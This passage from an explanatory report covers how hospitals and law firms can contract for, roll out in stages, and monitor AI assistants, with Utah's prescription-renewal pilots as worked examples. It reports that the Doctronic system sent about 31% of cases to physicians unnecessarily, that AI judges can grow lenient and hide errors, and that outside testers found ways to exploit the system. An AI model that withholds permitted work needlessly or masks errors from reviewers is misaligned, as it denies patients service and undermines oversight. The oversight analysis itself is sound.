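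- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline;
- it supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explains the fourth condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. It recommends telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and what its limits are. The FDA also considers whether the decision is urgent, because a clinician in an emergency may not have time for review.

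For a drug assistant, the basis of a recommendation would include the guideline it cites. If the citation is fabricated, the doctor has nothing to review. If the guideline is real but covers different patients, the doctor can review it and still be misled, as some of the physicians who used CORA were. Showing sources can help keep a product outside FDA review without anyone at the agency checking whether those sources support its answers. The hospital then has to check this itself or make the supplier prove that they do.

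Passing this test does not determine who pays if a patient is harmed. A malpractice claim usually depends on whether the clinician gave reasonable care, and a hospital may also be liable for its staff. A claim against the developer would raise separate questions about the product and the contract.

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the developer and the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires the developer to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would fail in this duty if it gave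 the job to a pharmacist who had no time or power to reject an answer.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help a court research and interpret the law, but not a law firm's own research assistant. A hospital's drug assistant would generally be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028.

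A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a defective system's advice could claim compensation from the developer without proving negligence. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a company that lost a lawsuit because of an invented case.

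### Terms a buyer can demand

Until such rules apply, the contract gives a buyer the best chance of making a developer share responsibility. Advertised claims are a poor substitute for contract terms. *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that Charlotin compared legal suppliers' past and present marketing and found that most had overstated how well they prevented hallucinations and later backtracked.

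| Term | What the supplier should agree to | What the buyer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed error rates | Give separate rates for fabricated and unsupported citations, per claim and per answer, with the share of questions declined | Who wrote and graded the questions, and which version they tested |
| Links to full sources | Link each claim to the exact passage within the complete document, and show whether it is still current | Whether staff can open the sources without another subscription |
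| Notice of updates | Give 30 days' notice before changing the model, search system or settings, and allow the buyer to stay on the old version while testing | Whether "update" includes a change of model under the same product name |
| A named reviewer | Name the person responsible for expert review and for answering reports of errors | Whether that person can withdraw a faulty feature |
| Records | Keep each question, answer and retrieved source for an agreed period | Whether the records protect confidential client or patient information |

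A record of the product's answer would help when people disagree about where an error came from. In *Fletcher*, the judges spent considerable effort looking for the source of the quotations and never found it. With a record, a firm could show whether the product invented a quotation or a lawyer added it later, and a supplier could find and correct the fault.

An error rate in a contract has little force unless the supplier faces consequences for exceeding it. The buyer could ask for a refund, payment of the costs an error causes, or the right to leave without penalty. A supplier will probably resist unlimited liability, since it can't control whether a lawyer reads the cited case. A reasonable compromise would make the supplier pay, up to an agreed limit, when its product links a claim to a passage that plainly doesn't support it, and leave the buyer responsible for claims its staff added.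 A small firm may have no power to negotiate these terms, but it can ask several suppliers for their error rates and choose one that provides them.

The buyer also needs its own named reviewer. For a court filing, this should be a lawyer who opens every source and has the authority to delay the document. The Delaware lawyer who received the brief at the last minute was responsible for it but had little chance to review it. A firm could set a deadline, such as two working days before filing, after which any new citation must go back to the reviewer. The contract can make the supplier pay for some of the damage from an error, but it can't relieve the lawyer of their duty to the court.

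## Widening access in steps and checking after release

A hospital can start by giving a model to a few trained users while experts review every answer, then add users and review a smaller share of answers as the evidence builds up. Before any doctor uses the model, the hospital should write down what result would permit each step and what finding would reverse it. The table shows how it might do this for the drug assistant, which would answer 10,000 questions a week once every ward had it.

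| Stage | Users | Review | Evidence for moving on | Finding that reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 trained doctors on one ward | A pharmacist approves every answer | No serious error in 300 draft answers, and pharmacists catch at least 80% of planted errors | A repeated serious error, such as missing kidney doses: return the model to the developer |
| 2 | 200 doctors on several wards | Pharmacists check 200 random answers a week within a day, and approve high-risk answers in advance | No more than one serious error in 1,600 answers | Two serious errors in one week's sample, or one that harms a patient: return to stage 1 |
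| 3 | All doctors | The same as stage 2, for as long as the hospital uses the model | None | The same findings: return to stage 2 or restore the previous version |

These numbers are only examples. One serious error in 1,600 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30 serious errors a week at full volume. A hospital whose doctors have a lower rate of serious errors without the model needs a stricter limit. A children's ward should begin at stage 1 even if the adult wards have reached stage 3, because its doctors ask different questions.

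### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has a similar plan for an AI system that renews prescriptions, with physician review that relaxes after a set number of patients. State law allows officials to suspend some rules for a company while it tests an AI product, and the health technology company Doctronic was the first to use this for renewals. The system serves patients and doesn't supply citations to professionals, so it provides no evidence of how well review catches false references.

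The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the rules for a system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system compares the photograph with pharmacy dispensing records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. It sends unclear cases to a physician.

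For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends each renewal directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds only that the company must show "consistent safety" before phase two. Officials could therefore decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

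The first phase is also small for the number of drugs. With 250 patients and 190 drugs, physicians would see an average of 1.3 patients per drug, and none for many of the rarer ones. The signed agreement refers to 250 patients, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the requirement as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be much stronger evidence.

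A percentage is a poor way to set the size of the later sample. If the service renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample would contain only 50. If 1% of renewals had a serious error, a sample that small would have a 39% chance of including one. A fixed minimum sample size would avoid this.

### Results from the first five months

The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that in the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed only these disputed cases, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. After the second review, 97% of all recommended renewals had approval from at least one physician.

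When the system passed a case to a physician, the physician considered this appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious 31%. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but it would also change the product, so the state should then restart its count of the first 250 patients.

The physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

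After seven months the pilot was still in phase one, so these results can't show whether patients remain safe once physicians stop approving renewals in advance. It is also unclear how closely physicians will check phase two, because Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample but the agreement requires review of all 1,000 patients.

### The medical board's objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who renew without one could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

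The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that officials could change or cancel the pilot. This is a good answer for phase one, but the board's objection matters most in the later phases.

The board may also have compared the system with better care than many patients get. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) noted that clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. But the office accepted that dispensing records lack laboratory results and recent diagnoses, which matter most for the long-term conditions the pilot covers. It recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full medical records, because an estimated 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a requirement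 could exclude many of them.

The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and asking patients about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. It argued against requiring full records partly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring test results for those three drugs and for the diuretic chlorthalidone, so some drugs that need tests were evidently still on the list. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

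Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised these concerns about particular drugs. The agreement rate might never have revealed them, because a sample of 250 patients could easily include nobody who takes flecainide. An organisation planning a staged release should have outside specialists read the list of permitted uses before stage 1, while it is still easy to change.

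### Later pilots with pass marks

Utah's later agreements are more precise. Legion's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires the system's decisions to match physicians' decisions at set rates. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Nolla must also catch every "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not get the drug without a physician's involvement.

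| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterwards | Final sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month | None stated |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

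Doctronic's 91% agreement would not meet either of the newer standards. Its 97% figure would meet Nolla's but not Legion's, so anyone setting a standard also has to specify whether a second physician can overrule the first.

Nolla's rule on hard stops is useful because it separates dangerous mistakes from ordinary differences of opinion. But if only ten of the first 100 patients should be stopped, a system that stops all ten could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%. Nolla could test more of these cases by adding simulated patients who don't qualify for the drug.

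Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot was approved, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state has also added outside evaluators.

### Telling a change in the product from a change in the judge

A product that passed every stage can still get worse. Its supplier may update the underlying model. When a new guideline joins the document collection, the search may keep returning the old one. Users' questions change as new wards join and doctors grow confident enough to ask harder ones. If an AI judge monitors the answers, its developer may update it too.

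Suppose the judge flagged 3% of the drug assistant's answers last month and 2% this month. Either the answers have improved or the judge is missing more errors. To find out which, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge score the same set of expert-labelled cases again. The hospital could keep 300 old answers, 60 of which contain errors that pharmacists have confirmed. If the judge flagged 48 of the 60 last month and only 30 this month, it has changed, because the answers are the same.

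| Flags on new answers | Flags on the saved answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Fewer | The judge is more lenient, and the product may not have improved |
| Fewer | The same | The product is better, the questions are easier, or the product makes new errors that the judge misses |
| The same | Fewer | The product may be worse, with a more lenient judge hiding it |

Scores may rise after an update because the product improved or because the questions got easier. To tell which, the hospital can test the new version on a fixed set of old questions and have pharmacists grade the answers. This test can't show how well the automated judge handles this month's questions, so pharmacists also need to review fresh answers.

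Those fresh answers must include ones that the judge passed. Suppose the judge flags 300 of the 10,000 weekly answers and pharmacists confirm a serious error in 20 of them. They also review 800 passed answers over a month and find two serious errors, or 0.25%. That suggests about 24 more each week among the 9,700 passed answers, which would mean the judge is finding fewer than half of the serious errors. The estimate is rough, since two errors in 800 are compatible with about 3 to 90 a week. If the judge also blocks answers, pharmacists should sample the blocked ones to find out how many were sound.

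### What 200 reviews a week can show

At six minutes each, reviewing 200 random answers takes 20 hours a week, or about half of one pharmacist's time. If serious errors occur in 1% of answers, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

| True rate of serious errors | Serious errors in 10,000 answers | Chance of at least one in the sample | Chance of at least two |
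|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 63% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 18% | 2% |

A week without a serious error is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low. If the pharmacists catch only 70% of the errors they see, the 87% falls to about 75%.

The table also shows why the staged plan reverses a step after two errors rather than one. If a single error triggered the rule, a model with an error rate of 0.1% would trigger it about nine times a year. Requiring two errors reduces that to about once a year, and a rise to 1% would still trigger the rule within two weeks 84% of the time. The hospital should still investigate a single error, but it need not restrict access.

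The weekly rule is slow to catch smaller increases, so a hospital could track serious errors with a simple cumulative-sum chart, which adds up departures from expected performance over time. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose such charts for tracking how often clinicians disagree with a judge. Each week the hospital would add the number of serious errors found and subtract an allowance of 0.5, never letting the total fall below zero. One error a week for six weeks (six in 1,200 answers, or 0.5%) would never trigger the two-error rule, but it would bring the total to 3, which the hospital could set as the point for action.

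### Monitoring each use or a shared ability

When a hospital uses the same model for several jobs, checking each job separately can miss a fault they share. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping the checks by ability, such as summarising or translating. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally omits information, but only the combined results show that omissions happen when the input is too long. The hospital can then fix all three tools by shortening the input.

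Suppose reviewers normally find one omission in 200 outputs from each of three tools, and this month they find three in each. For a single tool, chance alone would produce three or more omissions about 8% of the time, so reviewers might not investigate. Across all three tools, chance alone would produce nine or more omissions only about 0.4% of the time.

But pooling can hide a fault. If one tool had five omissions and the others had none, the total would look unremarkable against the usual three, even though five from one tool would be a clear warning. The hospital should keep separate results for each use and combine them as a second check. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring, and they haven't tested the proposal in a hospital. They also suggest that people review the outputs AI judges flag. A hospital should have people review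 a random sample of the rest too.

A law firm's research assistant and brief-drafting tool both need to support claims with sources, so the firm could combine their citation results if both tools run on the same model. Several firms or hospitals could also pool their results if they record errors the same way.

### When to step back or withdraw

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting in advance the conditions for reversing a release, and applying them even if the judge's scores are improving. A report of serious harm, the return of a known error or a result beyond the agreed limit should prompt an immediate review. If the problem began with an update, the hospital can restore the previous version, provided its contract allows this. Otherwise it may be able to block only the affected questions.

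Full withdrawal makes sense when the hospital can't find the cause of a serious error, or when its reviewers can't reliably catch the error and the supplier can't fix it. The hospital should also withdraw the model if the supplier keeps changing it without notice. In Utah, the state or Doctronic can end their agreement at any time and for any reason, but without numerical limits, patients and doctors can't tell which results would lead the state to end it.

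Switching off a system can create risks. If an AI judge sends urgent questions to a pharmacist, disabling it removes that safeguard, so the hospital needs to test the replacement before release. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff may also lose skills they no longer practise, and recommend that professionals regularly do important tasks without AI. The hospital could turn off the drug assistant on one ward for a day every few months and check whether the doctors can still find the right dose and whether the pharmacy can handle the extra calls.
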